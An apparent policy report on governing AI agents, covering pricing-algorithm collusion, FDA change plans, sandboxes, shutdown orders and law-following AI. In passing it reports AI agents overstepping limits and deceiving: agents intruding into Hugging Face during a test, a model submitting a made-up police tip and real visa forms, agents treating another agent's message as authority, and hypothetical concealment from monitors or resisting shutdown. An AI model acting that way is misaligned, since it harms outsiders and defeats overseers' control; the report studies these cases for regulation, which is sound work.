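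California's law, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing program as part of a conspiracy, or coercing anyone into adopting the program's recommended prices. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. This would help in another case like RealPage. But if both shops independently asked the same language model to set their prices, they would not obviously have conspired or coerced anyone.

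New York's law, in force since December 2025, goes further for rented homes. If landlords knowingly or recklessly set rents using software that combines several landlords' data to recommend rents, the law treats this as an agreement not to compete, so enforcers don't need to find a separate one. However, the law targets a method lawmakers already knew about, and a program that found another way to keep rents high might fall outside it.

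An audit could catch more because it tests what a program does. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit pricing algorithms with properties that support collusive prices, and enforcers test for those properties directly. Enforcers can rerun a program with different prices, which they can't do with a human manager. But auditors who looked only for punishment might misread the habits that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found.

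Jason Hartline and colleagues suggested in 2024 that auditors instead check whether a seller keeps passing up profitable price changes. If both shops charge $1.93, shop A could make another $7.60 that day by charging $1.66. A seller that repeatedly ignores such an opportunity needs to explain why. An honest seller might have a good reason, such as not wanting to annoy regular customers with frequent price changes.

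Prices can stay high even when a program passes this test. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed in 2025 that near-monopoly prices can arise, without either seller threatening the other, when one seller uses a program that learns from such missed opportunities and a competitor sets its prices to exploit that learning.

Only a rule about the prices themselves covers every strategy a pricing program might learn. American law has no general rule against high prices, and the Supreme Court said in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that charging monopoly prices is not unlawful in itself. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits dominant firms from charging unfair prices, and several firms can be dominant together. Unfair pricing cases are rare, partly because it is hard to prove what a fair price would have been.

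If the product's cost rose from $1 to $1.40, the competitive price would rise from $1.47 to about $1.82, which is more than the $1.79 GPT-5.2 charged in the experiment when the cost was $1. A regulator that missed the cost increase would punish shops that were competing honestly, and a fixed price cap of $1.79 could discourage them from stocking the product.

The American Antitrust Institute recommended a milder version for RealPage. The department would keep monitoring rents and reopen the case or change the settlement if the software still seemed to push them above the competitive level. Regulators could treat separate pricing programs similarly, auditing a program when its margins were unusually high and ordering its owner to change it if it failed the audit. An honest seller would then face an investigation instead of an automatic penalty. But the regulator would have to keep checking.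 When Calvano and his colleagues gave their programs new partners and let them keep learning, profits fell sharply at first and then partly recovered.

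## Medical software and test schemes: permission to change within set bounds

A pricing program can pass an audit and learn something new the next day, so regulators that approve learning systems also have to decide how to handle later changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical software get some future changes approved in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. Regulatory sandboxes let a company try a product under supervision before anyone knows how well it works. A 2026 proposal would apply a similar idea to every action an AI agent takes. These approaches work well for changes and actions that someone can describe in advance, but much less well for new kinds of behaviour.

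### What FDA approves in advance

A company normally needs FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with new data, this could mean a new application every time the company retrains it. In December 2022 Congress made an exception for changes that follow a "predetermined change control plan", which FDA reviews together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain:

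- The description of changes lists a limited number of specific changes. It also covers how often they will happen, whether people or software will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The testing protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test the new version and release it. It includes the results that the new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

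A company may want to reduce false alarms from a patient monitor. The main risk is that the monitor will also miss more emergencies, so the protocol should test for both false alarms and missed emergencies.

A plan cannot allow changes to what the device is for. It can cover changes the software makes automatically, although FDA suggests companies set boundaries on these.

If a company makes a significant change outside its plan without a new application, FDA can seize the device or ask a court for an injunction. Selling such a device can also be a crime, and the basic offence does not require intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over food stored in a rat-infested warehouse, because his position gave him the power to prevent the problem. Prosecutors would therefore not have to prove intent, which is their main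 difficulty under the hacking law.

### A permitted change and a new application

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses lung scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The original version used only the scans. On 7 November, the FDA cleared a change plan that permits three kinds of change: a new model design, new training data and extra inputs such as the patient's age (FDA, 2025). Each new version must perform about as well as the previous one, or better.

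Imvaria then developed a version that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Imvaria's chief executive, compared both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, and the old one identified 34. The new version also correctly classified 191 of the other 217 patients, up from 188.

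These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the protocol only required evidence that neither success rate had fallen by 10 percentage points or more, not proof that the new version was better. The share of patients correctly identified as having the disease rose by 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 9.1. The other success rate also met the requirement, so Imvaria did not need a new application for this change.

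A margin of 10 points could allow a device to get gradually worse. If three successive updates each lost 4 points, each might pass, but the device would have lost 12 points in total. Fibresolve's plan limits this decline by requiring that every version also be shown to identify more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly classify more than 80% of those without it.

Imvaria would need a new application to use Fibresolve on a different group of patients. The device is for people whose doctors already suspect this type of disease. In January 2025, FDA separately cleared another Imvaria product, ScreenDx, which looks for signs of lung disease in scans taken for other reasons. Fibresolve's change plan would not cover that use, even if the software were just as accurate.

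Software can also acquire an ability nobody planned. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains a monitor that detects when intensive-care patients become unstable, and the new version turns out to predict instability before it begins. The company must apply again before marketing this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. This is sensible, since the company can keep the ability but has to show that it works. But this approach depends on the company noticing the ability, which could affect patients even if nobody notices it.

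### Few devices have a plan

Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024 had a change plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The low figure is unsurprising, because FDA did not finalise its guidance until that December. However, Eglovitch reported in May 2026, in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, that Patryk Dabek and colleagues had found most manufacturers still weren't using the plans. The researchers called this a "missed opportunity". *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising medical AI after its release, notes that companies generally lock their software once FDA has authorised it.

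There is less evidence on whether the plans are any good. FDA recommends that companies publish the performance a new version must achieve, but the public summary of Fibresolve's plan does not give the 10-point margin. We know it only because Imvaria's researchers published it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that developers can use one AI model to judge another's answers, but FDA's guidance does not specify how accurate the judging model has to be.

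The original version may also be a poor baseline. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports a study by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, who found that researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices for clinical effectiveness. If nobody knows whether the original version helped patients, we learn little from showing that a new one is no worse.

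Repeated testing also creates a statistical problem. If a test wrongly passes a bad version 5% of the time, a developer that tries 20 bad versions, each on new patients, has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops a way to control such errors while an AI system's procedure keeps changing. The system can approve a result, decline to approve it or pass the decision to a human expert.

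### Regulatory sandboxes

A change plan requires the company to know what it wants to change. The EU's general AI law, the AI Act, has a similar rule for high-risk systems, though *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a company must define its changes. For products that are not ready for approval, the Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company and a regulator agree on a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time, sometimes with real users. Despite the name, the test does not have to take place in an isolated computer environment.

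The Act, as adopted in 2024, gave each member state until August 2026 to have a sandbox running. The best-known scheme outside the EU is the one Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened in 2016 for financial products, including those that use AI.

| | EU AI Act | FCA |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Developers of AI systems that meet published criteria; small companies get priority | Firms with an innovative product that could benefit consumers and is ready to test |
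| What the regulator relaxes | No fines under the Act for participants that follow the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith; some public-interest projects may reuse personal data | The FCA can grant a restricted licence, waive some of its own rules or promise not to take enforcement action |
| Who is liable for harm | The participant | The firm |
| When the regulator can stop a test | When it finds a significant risk that the participant can't effectively reduce | When the firm breaks the agreed terms or puts customers at risk |

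Both schemes reduce the company's risk of punishment without reducing victims' right to compensation. This seems fair, because people harmed by an experiment did not agree to bear its losses. But victims may have to prove the company was careless, and a regulator's approval of the test plan could make that harder.

The power to stop a test is useful only if the regulator learns about problems in time. If OpenAI had run its hacking test under a plan that required it to report security alerts, a regulator could have stopped the test after the alert on 27 June, nearly two weeks before agents reached Hugging Face. The FCA also requires firms to prepare an exit plan so they can end a test at any point with minimal harm to customers.

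The EU Act also lets companies test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, usually for up to six months. Participants must normally consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The second condition would rule out many tests of agents that send money or delete data, unless someone could undo those actions.

Evaluations have mostly measured whether sandboxes help companies. The FCA reported in 2017 that it had accepted 50 of 146 applications in the first year, and that about 90% of firms that completed tests in the first group were moving towards a wider launch. In a 2020 study, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, compared with firms that did not enter. Neither result shows that customers were safer. The EU's sandboxes are too new for similar studies. Spain chose 12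 AI systems for an early pilot in 2025, and the main published result has been a set of guides to complying with the Act.

### Delegation envelopes

FDA approves versions of a product, and a sandbox covers a whole trial. An AI agent might take thousands of actions a day, so a regulator or deployer would need a rule that the agent could apply to each one. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action must meet four conditions:

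- It fits the task the agent was given.
- It relies on acceptable evidence.
- It uses a permitted method.
- The agent has the authority to take it.

In one example, an agent that rebooks business trips may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Otherwise, it must ask for permission.

An agent often can't be certain that the conditions are met, so Armesto and Kolb also give a version that uses probabilities. The agent may act if

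Pr(all four conditions are met) ≥ α(severity of the action),

where α is the required level of confidence, which never falls as severity rises. The agent needs to be confident about all four conditions together. If they are independent and it is 97.4% sure of each, it is only about 90% sure of all four.

Armesto and Kolb do not say how to choose the thresholds. One method is to compare the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of asking. Suppose an agent is looking for a better battery material, and asking for permission costs $30 of a scientist's time. The agent is 90% confident that it is allowed to run each of two experiments. One uses a material the laboratory has plenty of, and the other would destroy a sample that is expensive to replace.

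| Experiment | Cost if the agent was wrong to run it | Required confidence | Expected cost of acting at 90% | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and reversible | $100 | 70% | $10 | Runs it |
| Irreversible | $3,000 | 99% | $300 | Asks first |

The required confidence is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of a mistake. That is 70% for the cheap experiment (1 − 30/100) and 99% for the irreversible one (1 − 30/3,000). If asking cost less, both thresholds would rise.

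Like a broker's hard limit, this rule doesn't require a list of permitted experiments, but it depends on judgements about what an action means and whether the agent has permission. No law uses the formula, but a regulator could approve a set of thresholds in advance, much as the FDA approves the tests in a change plan.

### Where the bounds can fail

Someone has to score the severity of each action correctly. If the laboratory's system listed the rare sample as ordinary stock, the agent would need only 70% confidence and would destroy it without asking. Small risks can also add up. If the agent ran 100 cheap experiments at 90% confidence, about ten of those decisions would be wrong. Armesto and Kolb add that steps that are acceptable separately may not be acceptable together. For example, a company might let an employee draft or approve a payment, but not both.

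The agent may also misjudge how likely it is to be right. If it claims to be 99% sure but is right only 90% of the time, it will run the irreversible experiment at an expected cost of $300 when asking would have cost $30. One of OpenAI's agents treated another agent's "GO" message as permission to continue, and it might have reported high confidence that it had authority. An agent trained to complete tasks also has an incentive to be overconfident, because asking slows it down.

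A regulator could check for overconfidence by reviewing a sample of past decisions. Out of 1,000 actions that an agent was 99% confident were authorised, about ten should be unauthorised. If reviewers found 100, the deployer would have to correct the agent's estimates or restrict what it may do without asking. Armesto and Kolb report no experiments, so nobody yet knows how well their rule would work in practice.

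An agent's past decisions are a poor guide to how well it will judge a new kind of action. It may be accurate about routine experiments and badly wrong about one that nobody has tried. Agents facing an impossible task, as many of OpenAI's probably were, are especially likely to try something unusual because the ordinary approaches have all failed.

The safest response is to give any unfamiliar action the highest severity score, so that the agent has to ask permission. The FDA does something similar when it requires a new application for an ability that the plan didn't anticipate. This would often interrupt an exploratory system, and it works only if the agent recognises that an action is unfamiliar.

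## Government orders to stop or withdraw an AI model

A regulator can approve a system and later learn that it is dangerous. The European Commission can now order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task), but it doesn't appear to have issued such an order yet. The United States has no law written for this purpose. In June 2026 the government used export controls instead, and Anthropic switched off two models worldwide within hours. This was far quicker than a lawsuit, but Anthropic had no hearing and received only verbal evidence. No government can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

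### What the EU can order

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for the general-purpose models inside them. The strictest rules on systems apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring, lending and running critical infrastructure. A person must be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar. The system must log events automatically, and the developer must generally keep the logs for at least six months. A developer with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The developer must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within two days if they seriously disrupt critical infrastructure.

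The required stop button lets a developer obey a later order quickly, which Knight Capital could not have done, and the required logs let an authority check whether the developer has fixed a fault. If a system poses a risk, national authorities can order the developer to fix, withdraw or recall it, with a deadline of at most 15 working days.

The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties but left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models on schedule.

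| Duty or power | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Human oversight, logs and correction of faults in high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Incident reports on high-risk systems | In practice, the same dates, because the definition of high-risk applies only from then |
| Developers' duties for general-purpose models, including incident reports on the most capable ones | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
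| Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate, restrict, withdraw, recall and fine | 2 August 2026 |

The Commission can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself, through the developer's interface or with access to the source code. It can then tell the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must hear the developer before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

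The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine, restriction or withdrawal under these powers by early December 2026. It had held them for only four months, and it can request information without announcing the request.

A model that its developer uses only internally is mostly outside these rules. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI's unreleased research model would therefore probably have been outside the Commission's powers even if those powers had applied during the Hugging Face intrusion. The Commission could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had not intended to run such a test.

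### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). At 5.21 p.m. the company received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving access to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

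The government was worried about people misusing the models, not about an agent exceeding its authority. It believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. But officials could try to use the same power against a model whose agents were out of control.

Export controls require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad, and giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never as broadly as in this directive.

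The order's legal basis is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on Commerce's powers to control emerging technologies essential to national security and to stop technology reaching foreign military intelligence. Commerce had never treated access to a model as an export. In three advisory opinions, it had told companies that remote access to software was not an export unless they also transferred the technology or source code. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought Commerce lacked this power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still considers the order legally plausible, partly because a model's answers about cyberattacks might themselves count as controlled technology.

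The due-process objection is that the government gave Anthropic no fair chance to answer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic said that the technique it had seen revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. David Sacks said instead that a trusted partner had shown that Fable could help operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. There was no hearing to settle who was right. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of Commerce's export control bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to.

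In a real emergency, American law lets officials act first and hold a hearing later. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let a city destroy rotten poultry without a prior hearing because the owner could sue afterwards. The lack of a hearing on 12 June is therefore less troubling than the lack of a clear way to get one in the following weeks. Congress has exempted export control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't ask a judge to decide whether the decision was reasonable.

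Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in late June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce ended the order on 30 June, which probably left the court with little to decide. By then Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable had been unavailable to the public for 18 days. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no standard way to assess such risks and no proportionate remedies for them.

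### The House kill switch bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, would create an explicit shutdown power. It would cover AI systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offering them earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to be able to stop the model running, cut off users and shut the whole system down.

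The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after any of these events:

- Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

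The Secretary could issue an order without proving that a person intended harm. But the definition of loss of control is broad enough to include some ordinary reward hacking, so a Secretary looking for a reason to act could often find one. The main protection for companies is that the order must be proportionate. If one customer's agent caused the problem, the Secretary should probably suspend that account and leave the model running.

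All four triggers exclude events during structured testing. OpenAI could argue that this exempts the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents were taking a test throughout. The government could answer that an attack on another company's servers is not part of any test. The company must also have earned its $500 million in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this requirement would exempt a new model, which had no revenue that year. The Secretary could fix the revenue gap by rule, but only Congress could remove the testing exception.

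A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Once it received a shutdown order, it would have to preserve the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves) and its telemetry (the automatic records of how it ran). This matters because investigators can rerun a model to learn why it failed only if the developer hasn't deleted it. However, the duty starts only with the order, so a company could lose useful records before then.

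Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day, nearly 15 times the daily revenue of one that just meets the revenue threshold. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

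The bill would not have authorised the June order if the only evidence was a way around Fable's safeguards, because none of the bill's triggers had occurred. But it would not repeal Commerce's powers, so a government that could not meet the bill's conditions could still try export controls. Like the liability bills, it has until early January to pass.

*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that a kill switch addresses the wrong problem. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time in July, but it didn't know they were inside Hugging Face. Klonick prefers mandatory incident reports, mandatory independent audits of how developers contain their tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. This reading of the Hugging Face case is persuasive, although a shutdown power would still matter if a developer knew about a danger and refused to act.

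### Incident reports and the false police tip

Neither California's nor New York's incident-reporting law lets an official shut a model down. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the EU's rules mostly don't cover. New York's law, which applies from 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws don't specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep.

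In October, Anthropic disclosed incidents that such laws might not cover. In a July test, one of its models was interacting with randomly chosen websites when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It posed as someone who might know about a case and submitted a made-up tip (The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026)). In another test, a practice copy of a US visa form failed to load, so a model found and used the real form. Anthropic's models submitted 20 visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August, but the State Department processed none.

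The authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip. But the company told the White House that it had discovered the incidents in late September, and it reported them on 8 and 9 October. If that is right, most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the incidents, so a duty to monitor tests would have done more to shorten it than a reporting deadline. A 15-day deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident would have changed little, and Anthropic may have met it. New York's 72-hour deadline would have forced an earlier report, but only if the false tip counted as a safety incident.

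On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials responsible for AI policy, told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. The group called this "not optional" but named no statute or penalty. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the full statement, which referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers that President Trump has called "morally binding". Officials generally need a statute to create a legal duty, so a company that ignored the notice might anger the White House without breaking any law.

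The group first met formally six days later, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules, although a senior Pentagon official will design a system for reporting incidents. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices the next day, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that at the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

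The group has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This could make companies more willing to report. But if the protection also covered the conduct that led to the incident, a careless developer could avoid a penalty by reporting promptly.

### What a shutdown order has to reach

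A hosted model runs only on servers that its developer or the developer's partners control. Copies may run in many data centres, including those of cloud companies that resell access, and an order has to reach all of them. The June order showed that a developer can carry out such an order within hours.

Agents that customers run are harder to stop. Suppose a shop runs an agent on its own server, and the agent uses a hosted model to choose each step. If the developer shuts the model down, the agent can't use it for further decisions. But any program the agent has already started will keep running, and any passwords it has copied will still work. The shop may also have set the agent to switch to another company's model when the first is unavailable, in which case an order to one developer would interrupt the agent for only a few seconds.

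Shutting down a model also stops every harmless agent that depends on it, perhaps halfway through a payment or a delivery order. The kill switch bill therefore calls for the Secretary to consider slower or narrower measures, such as moving essential services to an earlier version of the model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights for download, nobody can recall them, and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy without contacting the developer again. A government could order the developer to stop distributing the weights and order platforms such as Hugging Face to remove them, but it could not find every copy on private computers. The EU's power to recall a model would therefore be of little use. The kill switch bill covers companies that provide access through a hosted service or similar means, so it might not cover a developer that only publishes weights. A government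 can fully control these models only before the developer publishes them.

### Registering agents and revoking their authority

Another approach is to leave the model running and withdraw one agent's permission to act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes this "legal kill switch" as part of a design called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. A registry would link each AI system to at least one legal person responsible for it. Digital legal documents, cryptographically tied to the system's registry entry, would set out what the system may do. Software would check the agent's acts against those documents and the relevant law as the agent worked.

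Suppose a registered purchasing agent starts placing orders that its owner never wanted. The owner revokes its authority, and every supplier that checks the registry refuses the next order. This would work regardless of which model the agent used or where its copies were running. Suppliers could also use the registry to find out whom to sue, much as people can with a robotaxi's permit.

This design is untested. The open questions Blycha and colleagues list include empirical validation, who would govern the registry, and how attackers might defeat it. They recognise that some participants will stay outside the framework, and want organisations to admit only registered agents. A registry would have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face only if the routes they used had required a valid registration. It could still be useful for payments, where a few banks and card companies could refuse unregistered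 agents.

### Speed, court review and the risk of abuse

| Power | Speed | Legal basis | Review by courts | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Probably weeks or months | Explicit | EU Court of Justice | Lower, because the developer can respond before a fine |
| US export controls | Hours | Disputed | Limited | High, because the order can be secret and target one company |
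| Kill switch bill, if passed | Possibly hours | Explicit | Federal appeals court | Moderate, because the triggers are broad |
| October notice | Cannot itself stop a model | None stated | Little to review | Informal pressure |

The risk of abuse is real. In February and March 2026, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's evidence "slim". The ruling doesn't prove that the June order was also retaliation, but the suspicion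 was hard to dispel because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

Arbitrary orders can also make AI less safe. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) warns that companies may disclose fewer weaknesses if disclosure can lead to a recall. It recommends written notice, a chance to respond and correct the problem, fixed timelines and a right of appeal. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models under a fair statutory process, so much of the disagreement is about procedure.

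A better rule would let officials act within hours but make their orders expire unless a judge extends them. A long hearing before every order would be too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Temporary restraining orders in federal courts already work similarly, and normally expire within 14 days if the judge has not heard the other side. With the same limit, Commerce would have had to justify its June order to a judge by 26 June, four days before it ended the order.

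## Building AI agents to obey the law

A shutdown order can work only after someone notices that a model is dangerous. A more ambitious approach would require developers to build AI agents that refuse to break the law, even when their principals tell them to. Lawmakers could create this duty without making agents legal persons, but it is much less certain that developers can build such agents. In recent tests, many agents broke rules that kept them from reaching a goal, and some of the best-behaved models may have detected signs that they were being tested.

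### Duties without legal personhood

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents in high-stakes work comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law. An agent would serve its principal only within those laws, so it would refuse an order to hack a competitor and would not choose phishing to make a new business profitable. The paper calls an agent that is loyal without such limits an "AI henchman".

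AI agents currently have no legal duties, because those duties fall on people and organisations. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare saying that AI systems should follow the law to saying that cows should. They propose making AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. An agent could then itself break a law against hacking, but being a legal actor would not entitle it to own property or sue.

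A legal duty placed on an AI agent would mainly serve as a standard, since the agent cannot pay damages or go to prison. A regulator could test the agent against it before release, and a court could decide that the agent had broken the law without first finding a guilty human. The duty might also help make developers vicariously liable, since software without legal duties cannot commit a wrong for its developer to answer for.

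Older proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, which would limit an agent to a few simple rules. Current models can read statutes and judgments directly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. A model that can pass these exams can probably work out what most laws require, but it may not comply.

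### Why start with government

O'Keefe and colleagues see this duty as an addition to liability, which they expect to be weakest where governments use AI agents. American officials and public bodies are often immune from claims for damages, and a president can pardon people who commit federal crimes. Restraint therefore depends largely on officials' own willingness to refuse illegal orders. In a dissent in *Trump v. United States*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president ordering Navy commandos to assassinate a rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could be prosecuted if they obeyed, but the threat of prosecution would not deter AI agents trained only for loyalty.

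O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan describe a less dramatic case that may be more likely, in which a tax agency's AI agents choose the government's opponents for audits and leave no record of a decision to target them. The victims could not easily sue because they would have little evidence. Even if they could, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think officials should obey the law rather than break it and accept the penalty, and they want the same standard for software that does officials' work.

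They take no firm position on agents that private companies use, because police and civil courts can already do a good deal about them. At the 2025 workshop, some participants thought that rules like those on employers and employees would give companies enough reason to control their agents. Sceptics replied that insurers would end up paying, and that insurance doesn't seem to have improved companies' cybersecurity much.

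The Hugging Face intrusion supports the sceptics. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents an illegal order, and the company may owe nothing unless someone can prove it was careless. The workshop report also mentions agents that behave much worse than their principals, for example by committing crimes to carry out an innocent command. Holding the principal fully responsible may then be unfair, which is a good reason to want the agent itself to refuse to commit the crime.

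### Proof before deployment

Congress could enforce the duty through its control of spending. Under O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's plan, a federal agency would get money for AI agents only if it used a specified evaluation method to prove that they follow the law. Without that proof, it could not use agents for surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, policing or prisons. An agent that writes leaflets for national parks might not need such proof.

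*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) lists other tools in the original proposal. Developers and deployers could be liable for failing to take reasonable care, or for knowingly using an agent that doesn't comply with the law. Carelessness or knowledge would still have to be proved, unless lawmakers chose strict liability. Courts could also treat the contracts and official acts of non-compliant agents as void, but Robodebt showed that people may pay a void demand for years before anyone challenges it.

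It is hard to prove that an agent will refuse illegal orders. Suppose a tax agency tests an agent with 1,000 illegal orders and the agent refuses all of them. The agency can be 95% confident that the agent would obey fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such orders. But an agent that obeyed 3 in 1,000 would have a 26% chance of obeying at least one if officials later gave it 100.

The calculation relies on the unsafe assumptions that real orders resemble the test orders and that failures are independent. Officials who wanted an illegal audit would look for wording that gets the model to comply, and wording that works on one copy of a model tends to work on every copy. A human workforce is safer in this respect because an official who wants 100 audits may have to persuade many different people.

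### Fines and assets for AI systems

Another approach is to let the law act against the agent itself. Hernandez Delgado points out that Spanish law treats investment funds similarly: they can be sued and fined in their own name although they are not legal persons. Unit trusts authorised by Britain's financial regulator work in much the same way. An AI agent could be given its own assets, such as money set aside for computing, and a court could order payment from them. A regulator could also withdraw the agent's right to use computing power.

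The main objection, from Desai and Riedl, is that companies would use the software's independence to limit their own liability. If the compensation pool ran out, victims would not recover the rest of their losses unless the developer or deployer was also liable.

Kolt objects that punishing an agent won't deter it unless it values what it could lose, and that training it to value those things gives it a reason to resist shutdown. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that an agent trained for loyalty might "fear" disloyalty more than anything a court could do to it.

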